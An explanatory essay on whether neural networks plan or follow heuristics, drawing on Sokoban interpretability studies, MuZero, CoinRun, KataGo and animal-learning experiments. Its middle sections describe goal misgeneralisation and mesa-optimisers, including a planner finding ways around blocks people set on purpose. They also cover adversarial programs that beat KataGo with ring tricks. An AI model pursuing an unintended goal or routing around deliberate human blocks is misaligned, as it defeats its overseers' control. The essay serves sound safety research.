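# Whether a neural network plans or follows heuristics, and what that says about its behaviour in new situations

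## What does it mean for a neural network to plan?

In artificial intelligence, a system plans when it works out where a course of action would lead and uses the result to choose what to do. A system can instead follow heuristics, which are rules of thumb for choosing a move directly from the present situation. Programmers have written both kinds of system for decades, and anyone who can read the program can tell which kind it is. Neural networks are harder to classify because training produces their behaviour and nobody writes down the procedure they follow. Two networks can make the same moves on every puzzle their makers have tried, yet choose them in different ways.

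*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) opens with the claim that how a network generalises to new situations depends on whether it has learned to choose actions by heuristics or by planning. Testing that claim requires some agreement on what "planning" and "heuristic" mean.

### Networks, training and unfamiliar inputs

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, which might represent the colours of the squares on a game board. The first layer multiplies these numbers by its weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The next layer does the same with the first layer's results, and so on until the last layer gives the output, such as a probability for each possible move. The numbers computed along the way are called activations,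 and one run from input to output is called a forward pass. A recurrent network also carries some activations over from one step to the next, so a calculation can continue across several moves.

After training, a network's weights stay fixed, while its activations are recomputed for every input. Anything the network works out about a particular puzzle must therefore be in its activations, while any general procedure it uses to do so must be stored in its weights.

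Those weights start out random. A training program scores the network's outputs and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that improves the score, repeating this millions of times. In reinforcement learning, the score comes from rewards the network collects by acting in an environment. The reward defines success but doesn't specify how the network should achieve it.

Inputs that resemble the training data are in-distribution, even if those exact inputs were not in it. Taufeeque and colleagues trained their network on 900,000 computer-generated puzzle levels, each with four boxes on a ten-by-ten grid. A new level from the same generator is in-distribution, while one with a larger grid or more boxes is out-of-distribution because it differs systematically from everything in training. The border is not sharp, since the same collection of levels also includes sets that its makers selected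 because earlier networks had failed on them. These levels have the same grid size and number of boxes but are harder on average.

### Sokoban, and one small level

Sokoban is a Japanese puzzle video game from the early 1980s that is now a standard test for planning programs. The player walks around a warehouse, one square at a time, and tries to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square forward if the next square is free. The player can't push two boxes at once or pull a box, so a box in a corner stays there for good, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. For boards of arbitrary size, the game is PSPACE-complete, which places it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory, so nobody expects a quick rule that handles every level.

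Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) designed a family of "Cutoff" levels in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. The level below follows their pattern. In it, # is a wall, @ the player, $ a box and a dot a target.

```
##########
#   ######
#   ######
# @$.  $.#
#   ######
##########
```

Suppose the player follows the rule "push the nearest box to the nearest target". One step to the right pushes the first box onto the first target, but it also blocks the corridor. That single move makes the level unsolvable, because the player can't get past the box or pull it back, and pushing it further only jams it against the second box.

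A player who plans considers that same push, sees that it puts the second box out of reach, and looks for another solution. The player can walk round below the first box, push it up out of the way, go down the corridor, push the second box onto its target, then come back and bring the first box down and into place. This takes nineteen moves, four of them pushes, and the first push moves a box away from a target it was next to. The usual training rewards increase the incentive to make the bad push. Taufeeque and colleagues gave one point for every box that reaches a target and ten for finishing the level, and deducted a tenth of a point per step.

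The greedy rule works well on an open floor. A better rule, something like "don't push a box into the mouth of a corridor while another box lies beyond it", would avoid the trap without the network having to work out the consequences of its moves. A network could learn that rule too, so the right first move on this level is weak evidence of planning. The same is true of any single clever move, since one can nearly always think of a more specific rule that would produce it.

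### Plans, planning and search

A heuristic is a rule that maps features of the current situation to an action without working out the action's consequences. It can be crude or very refined.

A plan is a sequence of future actions that a system represents before taking them. To plan, the system needs some way to predict the result of an action. A transition model represents how each action changes the state of the world. In Sokoban, it would include the fact that stepping right into a box with free floor behind it moves both the player and the box one square to the right.

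Bush and colleagues count a system as planning if it meets all three of these conditions: it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and the plans influence what it does. A network that recognised the corridor level and retrieved the whole nineteen-move solution from its weights, as a chess player recites a memorised opening, would have a plan and act on it, but would not be planning because it had not evaluated the plan. A network whose activations contained a good route that had no effect on its moves would not be planning by that route either, even if an observer could read the route from the activations and use it to predict the player's path.

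Older definitions in reinforcement learning required the system to consult an explicit model of the world. Bush and colleagues drop this requirement and ask only that the system predict consequences by some means. They note that this is close to how classical AI and neuroscience use the word "planning". Their definition covers only planning at the moment of decision, so it excludes systems that use a world model during training to improve their habits and then act on the habits alone.

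Taufeeque and colleagues also distinguish having a plan from searching. They define a plan as a sequence of actions, perhaps abstract ones, that the system intends to take. A search algorithm considers many plans, evaluates each by its predicted outcome and picks the best. The distinction matters because search improves as it considers more plans and, with enough computation, handles new problems very well, whereas a system can have a plan without either advantage. They judged it conclusive that their own network represents a plan that causes its moves. The network's behaviour also suggested search, but they found very little sign of it in the activations.

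Planning in the three-condition sense falls between a bare plan and search. If a system sketches one route, finds it blocked and repairs it, the system has predicted consequences and acted on them, but it has not compared two candidates. One could reply that the repaired route is a second candidate. The line between repair and search is partly a matter of taste, so it is more useful to ask how many alternatives a system can consider and what it does with them.

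Look-ahead, a looser term, means using information about future moves to choose the present one, whether or not the system compares alternatives. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) contrasts look-ahead and search with "collections of simple heuristics". Its evidence for look-ahead is that a chess network represents later moves of the best line and that its choice of the present move depends on these representations. A network can do this while considering only one line of play.

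A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so its actions are tokens and a plan concerns a word still to come. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) argues that a representation of a future word in the network's activations counts as planning only if it causes the model to write that word later. For what the paper calls backward planning, the representation must also shape the words that lead up to it. The causal requirement is needed because, as with the Sokoban route that has no effect, a network can contain information about the future without acting on it.

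### Does the mechanism matter, or only the foresight?

All these definitions concern what happens inside the system. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Sokoban network that most of the later work examines, instead treats planning as a property of behaviour. Guez and colleagues observed that the usual definitions emphasise the mechanism, explicit look-ahead, over its effect, foresight. They asked whether a definition of planning should exclude a deep network trained on examples until it imitates a planning program almost perfectly. Their tests looked for things a planner should do well, such as making good use of extra time to think.

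This is partly right. If the imitation were perfect on every possible input, the dispute would only be about what to call it. But nobody can check every possible input, so the imitation can only be shown to hold on the cases someone has tried. An imitator that has absorbed thousands of patterns like the corridor rule and one that has learned to predict consequences may score the same on those cases but behave differently on a kind of level that neither has met. Bush and colleagues similarly object that other mechanisms may happen to produce planning-like behaviour in the environments studied. A definition based on mechanism takes that possibility into account, but it is much harder to apply.

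### Search written by hand, and planning that a network would have to learn

How hard it is to apply depends on how the system was developed. Reinforcement learning has two main branches. Model-based methods first obtain a model of the environment and then plan with it. Model-free methods learn directly from experience which actions lead to reward.

MuZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari video games, is model-based. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, describe three learned functions. The first turns what the program has observed into an internal state *s*. The second, the dynamics function, takes a state and a hypothetical action *a* and returns a predicted reward *r* and a new internal state:

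(*r*, *s*′) = *g*(*s*, *a*)

The third function estimates, from any internal state, which moves are promising and how well things will turn out. The designers wrote a conventional procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, that uses these functions. It starts from the present state, uses *g* to simulate an action, gets the estimates for the resulting state, and continues from there, gradually exploring the branches that look best more often. In board games it runs 800 simulations per move, then picks a move at random, with each move's probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

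MuZero's search is written into its source code, and an engineer could print out the tree of candidate moves. The search uses learned estimates to choose which branches to explore, so planning and heuristics are not exclusive even in the clearest case of planning. Parts of MuZero are also opaque, because training requires its internal states only to support good predictions, not to match real positions. When Schrittwieser and colleagues cut the search on Atari games to a single simulation, which leaves the choice to the network's first estimate, the program still played well. They suggest that the network had by then internalised the benefits of search. We can't tell from the scores whether that means better heuristics or some planning inside the network itself.

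The Sokoban network has no such built-in help. It takes in the board and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the total reward still to come. As it plays during training, the training program compares the reward that followed each move with that estimate, then makes moves that did better than expected more probable and moves that did worse less probable. Nobody gives the network the rules of the game, asks it to predict the next board, or supplies a procedure for comparing routes. Bush and colleagues sort well-known systems by how much of this their designers build in. AlphaZero, MuZero's predecessor, is given both the rules of the game and a handwritten search. MuZero learns its model but keeps the handwritten search. Thinker, a more recent system, also learns how to search, but still has an explicit model. The Sokoban network has neither an explicit model nor a handwritten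 search.

"Model-free" therefore describes how a network was trained and leaves open what the finished network contains. If predicting the results of pushes helps to earn reward, training may produce weights that do it. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) reports parts of a transition model in the weights of a network that was not trained to have one. Training could just as well produce a large stock of patterns, or a mixture that uses patterns for the easy levels and something closer to planning for the rest. All of these earn the same reward as long as the boxes reach their targets.

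What the network learned is spread over about 1.29 million unlabelled weights. The network is tiny compared with current language models, but it still has far too many weights to read like a program. Researchers can watch what it does on well-chosen levels, or they can read information from its activations and alter them to see whether its moves change.

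## Why would planning change how a network behaves in new situations?

Either approach takes a lot of work, even though the network being studied already solves most of its puzzles. The reason to do that work is that, according to Taufeeque and colleagues, generalisation depends on whether a network has learned to plan or to follow heuristics. The argument for this claim has three premises.

1. Different procedures can choose the same actions on every training input.
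2. On other inputs they can choose different actions, and the way each procedure works determines what it does there.
3. Records of inputs and outputs from training can't tell such procedures apart.

It would follow that anyone who wants to predict what a network will do on new inputs needs to know something about its procedure.

If two procedures choose the same action on every training input, any score calculated from those actions is the same for both, however much the procedures differ on other inputs. That follows from logic alone, but it is a substantive assumption that a procedure's structure determines its behaviour on new inputs in a way that someone could use to predict it. The greedy Sokoban rule fails wherever the obvious push blocks something, so a person who knows the rule can list its failures in advance. If a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depended instead on accidents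 of its individual weights, knowing that it "plans" would be of little help in predicting that behaviour.

The conclusion also leaves out an obvious alternative, testing the network on new inputs. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, give two reasons why testing may fall short. Results on one set of inputs may not hold on another, and if a network does something harmful with probability *p*, it takes on the order of 1/*p* trials to estimate how often. For a one-in-a-million failure, that means about a million trials. They imagine two networks, one slow and trusted, the other fast and untrusted, that behave alike in training. They would like a method, still hypothetical, for finding why the two agree there and then checking whether that reason still applies to an unfamiliar input.

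### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 training levels, and the greedy rule does no harm in 950 of them. A network that follows the rule solves 95% of the levels. A second network plans but sometimes miscalculates, about equally often on every kind of level, and it also solves 95%.

If both networks then play 1,000 new levels, and greedy play is safe in only 400 of them, the greedy network's score drops to 40%. The planner's score stays near 95% because its mistakes are unrelated to greedy traps. Anyone who expected the training score to carry over would be right about the planner but would greatly overestimate the greedy network, and measuring the training score more precisely would not have helped.

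However, the two networks fail on different training levels. The greedy network fails on the 50 levels that contain traps, while the planner's failures are scattered over all 1,000, so someone could tell them apart by comparing the results level by level. This is harder if the greedy network has also learned special rules for the most common traps, because then the two networks clearly differ only on unfamiliar traps.

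Suppose a third network plans, but only ten moves ahead. In the training levels, every bad push does its damage within ten moves, so this network also solves 95% of them. Suppose also that the damage comes later in 300 of the 600 new levels with traps. The network falls into those traps, just as the greedy one does. It solves 95% of the other 700 levels, which is about 67% of the whole set.

A fourth network looks far enough ahead but has learned the wrong goal. In all the levels so far, the four targets happened to form a block in the top right corner, and this network plans to get the boxes into that corner. It scores as well as the good planner on both sets. If someone moves the targets to the bottom left, it solves almost no levels, although it still gets the boxes to the top right about 95% of the time and avoids the traps on the way.

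| Network (invented figures) | Training levels | Greedy play safe in only 40% | Like training, but with the targets moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy rule | 95% | 40% | 95% |
| Planner | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Planner that looks ten moves ahead | 95% | 67% | 95% |
| Planner with the wrong goal | 95% | 95% | about 0% |

Three of the four rows describe planners, and those rows differ a good deal. To fill in the table, we would also need to know how far ahead each network looks and what outcome it plans for. When the targets are moved, the greedy rule does far better than the planner with the wrong goal, because the rule refers to the targets.

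### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

For safety, the wrong-goal planner is the most worrying of the four. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways an agent can fail in a new situation. In a failure of capability generalisation, the agent stops doing anything sensible. In goal misgeneralisation, it keeps its skills but uses them for something other than what the reward was meant to encourage. They think goal misgeneralisation might be more dangerous, because a competent agent can use its abilities to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent one causes accidents. Planning makes this worse because a planner can find another way to reach its goal when the first is blocked, even if people blocked it on purpose.

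People have discussed this worry publicly since at least 2016. Its best-known statement is *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues. Training is an optimisation process because it searches for weights that score well. It may sometimes produce a network that is itself an optimiser, searching for actions that do well by its own objective. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its inner objective may differ from the training objective, just as the fourth network's "boxes in the top right" differed from "boxes on targets".

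Their definition of a mesa-optimiser requires more than planning. In a post about the chess study by Jenner and colleagues, Jenner points out that the system must also represent its objective explicitly. He strongly suspected that the chess network sometimes compares several lines of play, but thought it quite unlikely that it represents its objective this way. It could compare lines using many chess-specific rules of thumb, without a separate representation of "win the game" that an engineer could swap for another goal. Some researchers have since applied the term mesa-optimiser to the Sokoban network.

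In 2019 the idea was mostly theoretical. Langosco and colleagues later gave what they describe as the first explicit examples of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning. The best known uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a computer-generated level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the experimenters put it in random places, the agent still dodged obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

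The goals "get the coin", "go to the end wall" and "move right" all fit the training levels equally well. The experimenters made the end wall passable to distinguish between the last two. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went straight through every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just in front of the wall, so two parts of the same network had learned different substitutes for the coin. In another experiment, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had given it no reason to prefer colour to shape.

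None of this shows that the agents planned. Langosco and colleagues state that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation and that goal misgeneralisation can occur without it. Their formal definition looks only at behaviour. It asks whether a path τ through the environment is more probable for an agent pursuing some reward *R* or for a device *d*, a policy that pursues nothing in particular:

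*p*_agent(τ) = Σ_R *p*(τ | *R*) η(*R*)

*p*_device(τ) = Σ_d *p*(τ | *d*) η(*d*)

Here η is the prior probability of each reward or device. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment while, on average, *p*_agent exceeds *p*_device. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that a policy heading for the goal's old location was an agent, compared with 0.07 for a policy that got lost when its starting point changed. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments.

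A set of rules for jumping over things and moving right would count as an agent under this definition. So a heuristic can do the wrong thing competently, just as a planner can, as long as the situation calls only for skills the heuristic already has. A planner is more capable, and more dangerous, in situations that call for skills the heuristic lacks.

Later work on CoinRun has mostly tried to fix the failure. Langosco and colleagues had already found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the original failure, then varied the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each training level. The resulting agent coped with coins anywhere in the level. The problem was harder to fix in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese in the top right corner. Agents there kept relying on the location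 until the cheese could appear anywhere in quite a large region.

*CoinRun* (2023) tested an agent that kept learning in new levels without being told when it had earned a reward. For comparison, a standard agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.13% of levels, and a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. Coins often lie in the path of an agent that isn't looking for them, and the paper suggests that the small difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. The paper reports that the agent that kept learning did learn the intended goal. It went back for the coin in a situation where the standard agent stayed stuck.

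All of these repairs depended on knowing which feature to vary or where to look for a conflict. That was easy in CoinRun because the experimenters had created the ambiguity themselves.

### KataGo, a planner with a blind spot

A planner that has the right goal and looks far ahead can still fail on unfamiliar inputs, because its plans are only as good as its transition model and its evaluation of the situations its actions lead to. The clearest example is KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for Go, a board game in which players capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Like AlphaZero, KataGo combines a neural network with a handwritten Monte Carlo tree search, so we know it plans without examining its activations.

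Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It practised against a frozen copy and could query KataGo's network to see how it would reply, but had no access to the weights. The first version got KataGo to pass too early and lose on points. This worked 99.9% of the time when KataGo played without search, but a hand-coded rule about passing stopped it. Wang and colleagues then retrained the attacker against KataGo with that rule in place, and it learned a much more robust strategy.

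The new attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It won 97.3% of games against a KataGo that searched 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimate makes it much stronger than the best humans. The attacker won 82% of 50 games when KataGo searched a million positions per move, and 72% of 50 when it searched ten million. Searching ten million positions takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Yet the attacker loses to amateurs. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer.

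KataGo's simulated moves follow the real rules of Go, so the fault lies in its evaluation of positions rather than in its transition model. For most of a game it goes on to lose, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and it often corrects this estimate only one move before the capture. A search that stops short of the capture relies on the network's estimates of the positions it reaches. If those estimates are wrong for a whole family of positions, looking at more of them mostly repeats the error. With more search, KataGo did win somewhat more games and judge the decisive positions somewhat more accurately. Wang and colleagues concluded that search improves robustness but will not produce a fully robust player on its own.

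In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from positions with such rings. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games, even when KataGo searched only 32 positions per move. After further training, the attacker was winning again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested KataGo's newer networks and two other defences. One was nine rounds of training in which an attacker looked for weaknesses and KataGo trained against them. The other replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the convolutional design might learn a local rule for judging whether a group is safe, which would then fail for large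 groups.

| Defence | Positions searched per move | Games won by a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None, 2022 network | 4,096 | 97% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

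The attackers had different amounts of training, so the percentages give only a rough ranking. Still, every defence failed against a new attacker, and the attacks in the table all used some form of ring. To a human, the variants look much alike and are no harder to defend against. Tseng and colleagues also found an unrelated trick in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing. This attack beat the December 2023 network in 91% of games when the network searched 512 positions per move, though it worked less well against deeper search.

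The defences did make attacks harder. An attacker trained from an early starting point beat the network from the nine-round contest in 81% of games at 512 positions per move, but in only 4% at 4,096. Defending against any one fixed attack is easy, so Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Their results don't cover versions of KataGo after the May 2024 network.

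KataGo's losses support the argument that the details of a network's procedure matter, but they also show that the labels "planner" and "heuristic" are too coarse to capture them. KataGo searches, but its search relies on a learned shortcut that judges positions from their features. The shortcut misjudges large rings, so the search does too. Someone who knew only that KataGo searches would have wrongly expected it to handle strange positions well, but knowing about this flaw would have let them predict the losses.

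The attacking program found the blind spot by playing against KataGo; nobody found it by studying the network's internals. Wang and colleagues later compared the network's activations on pairs of positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. They found a clear difference in a few channels of layer 26, and training on ring positions had changed the same channels.

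### Heuristics that carry over to new problems

Heuristics can also generalise very well. A walker who keeps one hand on the wall will get out of any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, however large it is. The rule requires no map or prediction. It works because all such mazes have connected walls, and it can fail in a maze with detached ones.

Neural networks can also learn rules that apply as widely. *Action Schema Networks* (2017) presents a network whose connections follow the structure of a planning problem, much as an image network's connections follow the layout of an image, so what it learns can be applied to any other problem from the same domain. *Learning Generalized Reactive Policies using Deep Neural Networks* (2017) describes networks trained to imitate a planning program's solutions. The learned policies generalised across problem sizes in experiments that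 included Sokoban. These policies are reactive, meaning that they pick each action directly from what they observe, and the networks have no built-in search.

In classical planning, "heuristic" usually means an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, which a search program uses to decide where to look next. Karia and Srivastava (2020), in *Learning Generalized Relational Heuristic Networks for Model-Agnostic Planning*, trained networks to produce such estimates. The estimates transferred to problems that had different objects from the training problems, and far more of them. This is the reverse of KataGo's case, because the learned shortcut is the part that generalises and the planner benefits from it. The reactive policies can also guide ordinary planning programs, and in their designers' tests they did so better than standard guides that involve no learning.

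The reactive policies don't prove that planning is unnecessary, because "reactive" describes how their designers set them up. A deep network that imitates a planner might have learned some planning of its own, and success on larger problems doesn't rule that out. Taufeeque and colleagues observe that Guez and colleagues rested their case for planning in the Sokoban network mainly on how well it generalised. If well-matched rules can generalise too, success on unfamiliar levels is weaker evidence of planning than it first appears.

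## How far can behaviour alone show that a network plans?

Guez and colleagues took a behavioural view of planning, so they looked for three signs of it in a network: learning from relatively little data, coping with unfamiliar situations, and solving more problems when given extra time to compute. Their results are probably still the strongest purely behavioural evidence that a network plans.

The Sokoban network has three layers, each with a set of memory values for every square of the board. It runs through all three layers three times before every move. Guez and colleagues compared this design with other plain networks and with networks that had some structure for planning built in.

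| Network | Planning structure built in | Test levels solved after 20 million training steps | After 1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Sokoban network | None | 80% | 99% |
| Large image network (ResNet) | None | 14% | 96% |
| Simpler image network | None | 25% | 92% |
| I2A | Simulates future moves | 21% | 84% |
| ATreeC | Layers arranged like a search tree | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | Layers that imitate dynamic programming | 12% | 56% |

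The three networks with built-in planning structure performed much worse than these plain ones. Their structures may suit other problems better, since the value iteration network learned fastest at first on a simple navigation task. Bush and colleagues note that networks of the same type as the Sokoban network also outperform MuZero at Sokoban, although MuZero certainly plans. A high score is therefore a poor guide to whether a system plans, and the case for planning depends on the more specific signs.

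### Little data and harder levels

A system that learns the rules of a game and works out the rest should need less experience, because the rules are much easier to learn than the value of every position. Guez and colleagues trained networks on 900,000, 10,000 and 1,000 levels. With 10,000, the Sokoban network did 6.5 percentage points worse on test levels than on its training levels. The gap was 33.5 points for a smaller version with one layer and one round of computation per move. With 1,000 levels, the networks solved fewer even of their training levels, and the researchers suspect that there were too few easy levels to prepare them for harder ones.

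Local rules can also make a network efficient with data. Boxes get stuck in all corners in much the same way, and the network's layers apply the same weights at every square, so what it learns from one corner applies to the others. Ten thousand levels therefore provide many examples of the same rule. The larger network also generalised better when Guez and colleagues trained both versions to imitate an expert player instead of using rewards. Its design clearly helps, but it could do so by making either planning or good rules easier to learn.

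The argument from generalisation is that no simple formula can give the right answer across an enormous number of layouts, while a planner can work out each new one. With seven boxes instead of the usual four on the same size of grid, the Sokoban network's success rate fell by only 3.5%, compared with 18.5% for the smaller version. I2A's fell by 34% in the same test, even though it was the only one of the three with a built-in simulator.

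This too can be explained without planning. A rule for getting one box to a target while keeping it out of corners works for each of seven boxes in turn, and fails only when the boxes get in each other's way. Most of the ordinary test levels may not require much more than that. Guez and colleagues selected the harder "medium" levels using a one-layer network whose memory they wiped at every step. This network solved about 95% of the ordinary levels, though it couldn't carry a plan from one move to the next. It could in principle have made a new plan at each move, but with only one round of computation.

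### Extra time to think

The third sign, improvement with extra computing time, is harder to explain without planning. A search program can examine more possibilities with more time, so its play should improve even though it learns nothing new about the level. A fixed rule that answers at once should gain nothing. Guez and colleagues made trained networks wait for up to ten steps at the start of each medium level, so that they went on computing while the board stayed the same. Networks of the same type as the Sokoban network solved about 5% more levels, while a simpler recurrent network without a separate memory for each square showed no such improvement.

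Taufeeque and colleagues trained the network again and found nearly the same thing. Six thinking steps raised the share of medium levels solved by 4.7%, with a larger gain on levels with long solutions, and the benefit dropped slightly beyond sixteen steps. On levels that the network solved with six thinking steps but not with none, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it had no thinking steps. The thinking steps largely prevented this greedy mistake, which is the kind that makes the corridor level unsolvable.

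Most of the benefit appeared within the first 70 million training steps. After that, it grew a little on hard levels but slowly shrank on medium ones. Taufeeque and colleagues speculate that the network was learning better heuristics for when to think, so it needed a forced pause less.

A rule that takes several rounds to apply could produce much the same results as planning, without the network ever working out what happens after a particular push. Suppose a network has learned the corridor rule, which forbids blocking a corridor when there is another box beyond it. Each layer mainly combines information from neighbouring squares, so detailed information about the far box may take several rounds to reach the mouth of the corridor. If the network has to move at once, it has only the information that a box is next to a target, so it pushes the box. After a few more rounds, the information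 about the far box arrives and the network doesn't push. Extra rounds would help more in larger or more winding levels, and would stop helping once the information had spread everywhere.

Taufeeque and colleagues compared how much thinking time the network needed with how much searching A\*, a standard search program, needed. A\* keeps a list of positions it could explore and always picks the one with the lowest total of moves made so far and estimated moves still to go. The number of positions it explores before finding a solution measures how much searching the level took. If the network searched in a similar way, it should need more thinking steps on levels where A\* explores more positions, but they found no such correlation.

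That counts against one kind of search more than against search in general. A\* depends on its estimate of the remaining distance, and Taufeeque and colleagues leave open the possibility that a network with a different estimate would find different levels hard. The drop beyond sixteen steps is equally ambiguous. A handwritten search can usually make use of much more time. Guez and colleagues report that a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% of the hardest levels in ten hours, while a larger relative of the Sokoban network solved 80% in under 48 minutes. But the Sokoban network had no "wait" action in training, so a long pause was unfamiliar and might have disrupted a planner as easily as a set of rules.

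It is hard to tell from success rates alone whether a network predicts consequences or spreads warnings across the board. Bush and colleagues found better evidence inside the network, where the plans they read from its activations became more accurate when it had extra time to compute.

### Habits that look like plans

Psychologists have long faced the same problem in telling whether an animal acts because it foresees a result or out of habit. Their traditional test is outcome devaluation. A rat learns to press one lever for one kind of food and a second lever for another. The experimenters then make one of the foods unpleasant, for example by pairing it with illness away from the levers. When the rat returns to the levers, they no longer deliver food. A rat that foresees which food each lever brings should avoid the lever for the food made unpleasant. A rat that acts from habit should press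 both as before, because nothing bad has ever followed either press.

The two-step task is meant to make the same distinction using hundreds of choices instead of a single test. In each round, a person chooses between actions A and B. Action A leads to state *a* 70% of the time and to state *b* otherwise, and action B does the reverse. In either state, the person chooses again and may get a reward. The chances of reward change slowly, so a person can get more rewards by keeping track of which state is currently better.

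Habit and planning lead to different choices when a reward follows a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses A, lands in *b*, which usually follows B, and gets a reward there. A simple habit makes them more likely to choose A again, since A was followed by a reward. A planner becomes more likely to switch to B, because *b* now looks good and B usually leads there. Psychologists call the habit "model-free" and the planning "model-based", and they took this switching as a mark of planning.

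Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed by simulation that agents that don't plan can produce behaviour that looks like planning. They mainly used a simplified version of the two-step task, in which each first action leads to its usual second state 80% of the time. Each second state offers only one action, which is rewarded 80% of the time in the better state and 20% of the time in the worse one. The two states swap roles every 50 rounds.

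One of their agents treats the last reward as a cue. It distinguishes only four situations, according to which state it last visited and whether it got a reward there, and learns by trial and error which first action tends to lead to reward in each. A reward in *a* means that *a* is probably the good state at the moment, and A usually leads there, so the agent learns to choose A after a reward in *a* without ever representing that A leads to *a*. It likewise learns to choose B after a reward in *b*, B after no reward in *a*, and A after no reward in *b*.

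| After choosing A and then... | Simple habit leans towards | Planner leans towards | Reward-as-cue agent leans towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| reaching *a*, reward | A | A | A |
| reaching *a*, no reward | B | B | B |
| reaching *b*, reward | A | B | B |
| reaching *b*, no reward | B | A | A |

The last two columns are identical. One can still distinguish this agent from the planner by looking further back, because its choice depends only on the previous round, while the planner's choice also depends on earlier rounds, with less weight on older ones.

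Another of their agents is harder to distinguish from a planner. After every round, it updates its estimate of which state is currently the good one, and it follows a fixed rule for what to do in each case. The influence of earlier rounds fades just as it does for the planner, and in the simplified task the two earned rewards about equally often. Akam and colleagues could separate them only by fitting a full statistical model of each agent to its choices. This worked on simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds, but they expected it to be harder with real subjects, whose sessions are usually much shorter and who may mix strategies.

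Even the simple habit can look like planning in the simplified task. An agent that already strongly prefers the better action tends to choose it, which usually leads either to the good state and a reward or, by a rare transition, to the bad state and no reward. The agent tends to repeat the choice after both outcomes because it already preferred that action, but a planner would repeat it too. Akam and colleagues confirmed that correcting the analysis for a general tendency to repeat good choices removes this false sign of planning.

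They do not think these problems undermine most of the human research, because people in those experiments usually play only about 200 rounds and the experimenters explain the structure of the task beforehand. The risk is greater with animals, which train for much longer and have time to discover the regularities. The Sokoban network is more like the animals, since it trained for a billion steps with no instructions.

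*Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* suggests making the habits fail by occasionally reversing which action leads to which state, and *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that does this. After a reversal, the best action following a reward in *a* is no longer always the same, so the fixed rules fail, while a planner only has to update its model. A sufficiently elaborate habit could in principle handle the reversals, but it would need to track combinations of recent actions, states and rewards.

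### A machine that looks everything up

Experiments could continue in this way indefinitely, each ruling out some habits but leaving more elaborate ones possible. The philosopher Ned Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) considers the extreme case. The paper is about intelligence, but its argument applies equally to planning.

A person can type only a finite number of different conversations in an hour. Block imagines that a large team of programmers lists every such conversation in which one side's replies are sensible. When someone types an opening remark, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After the person replies, it finds the conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on. The machine answers sensibly whatever anyone types, yet Block says that it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because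 the programmers did all the thinking beforehand.

Block compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliant moves, but the grandmasters came up with them. Similarly, if a search program worked out the best move for every possible Sokoban position and stored the results in a table, a machine that looked up its moves there would play perfectly without planning any of them. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it is produced. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply, calls his argument unsound and attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

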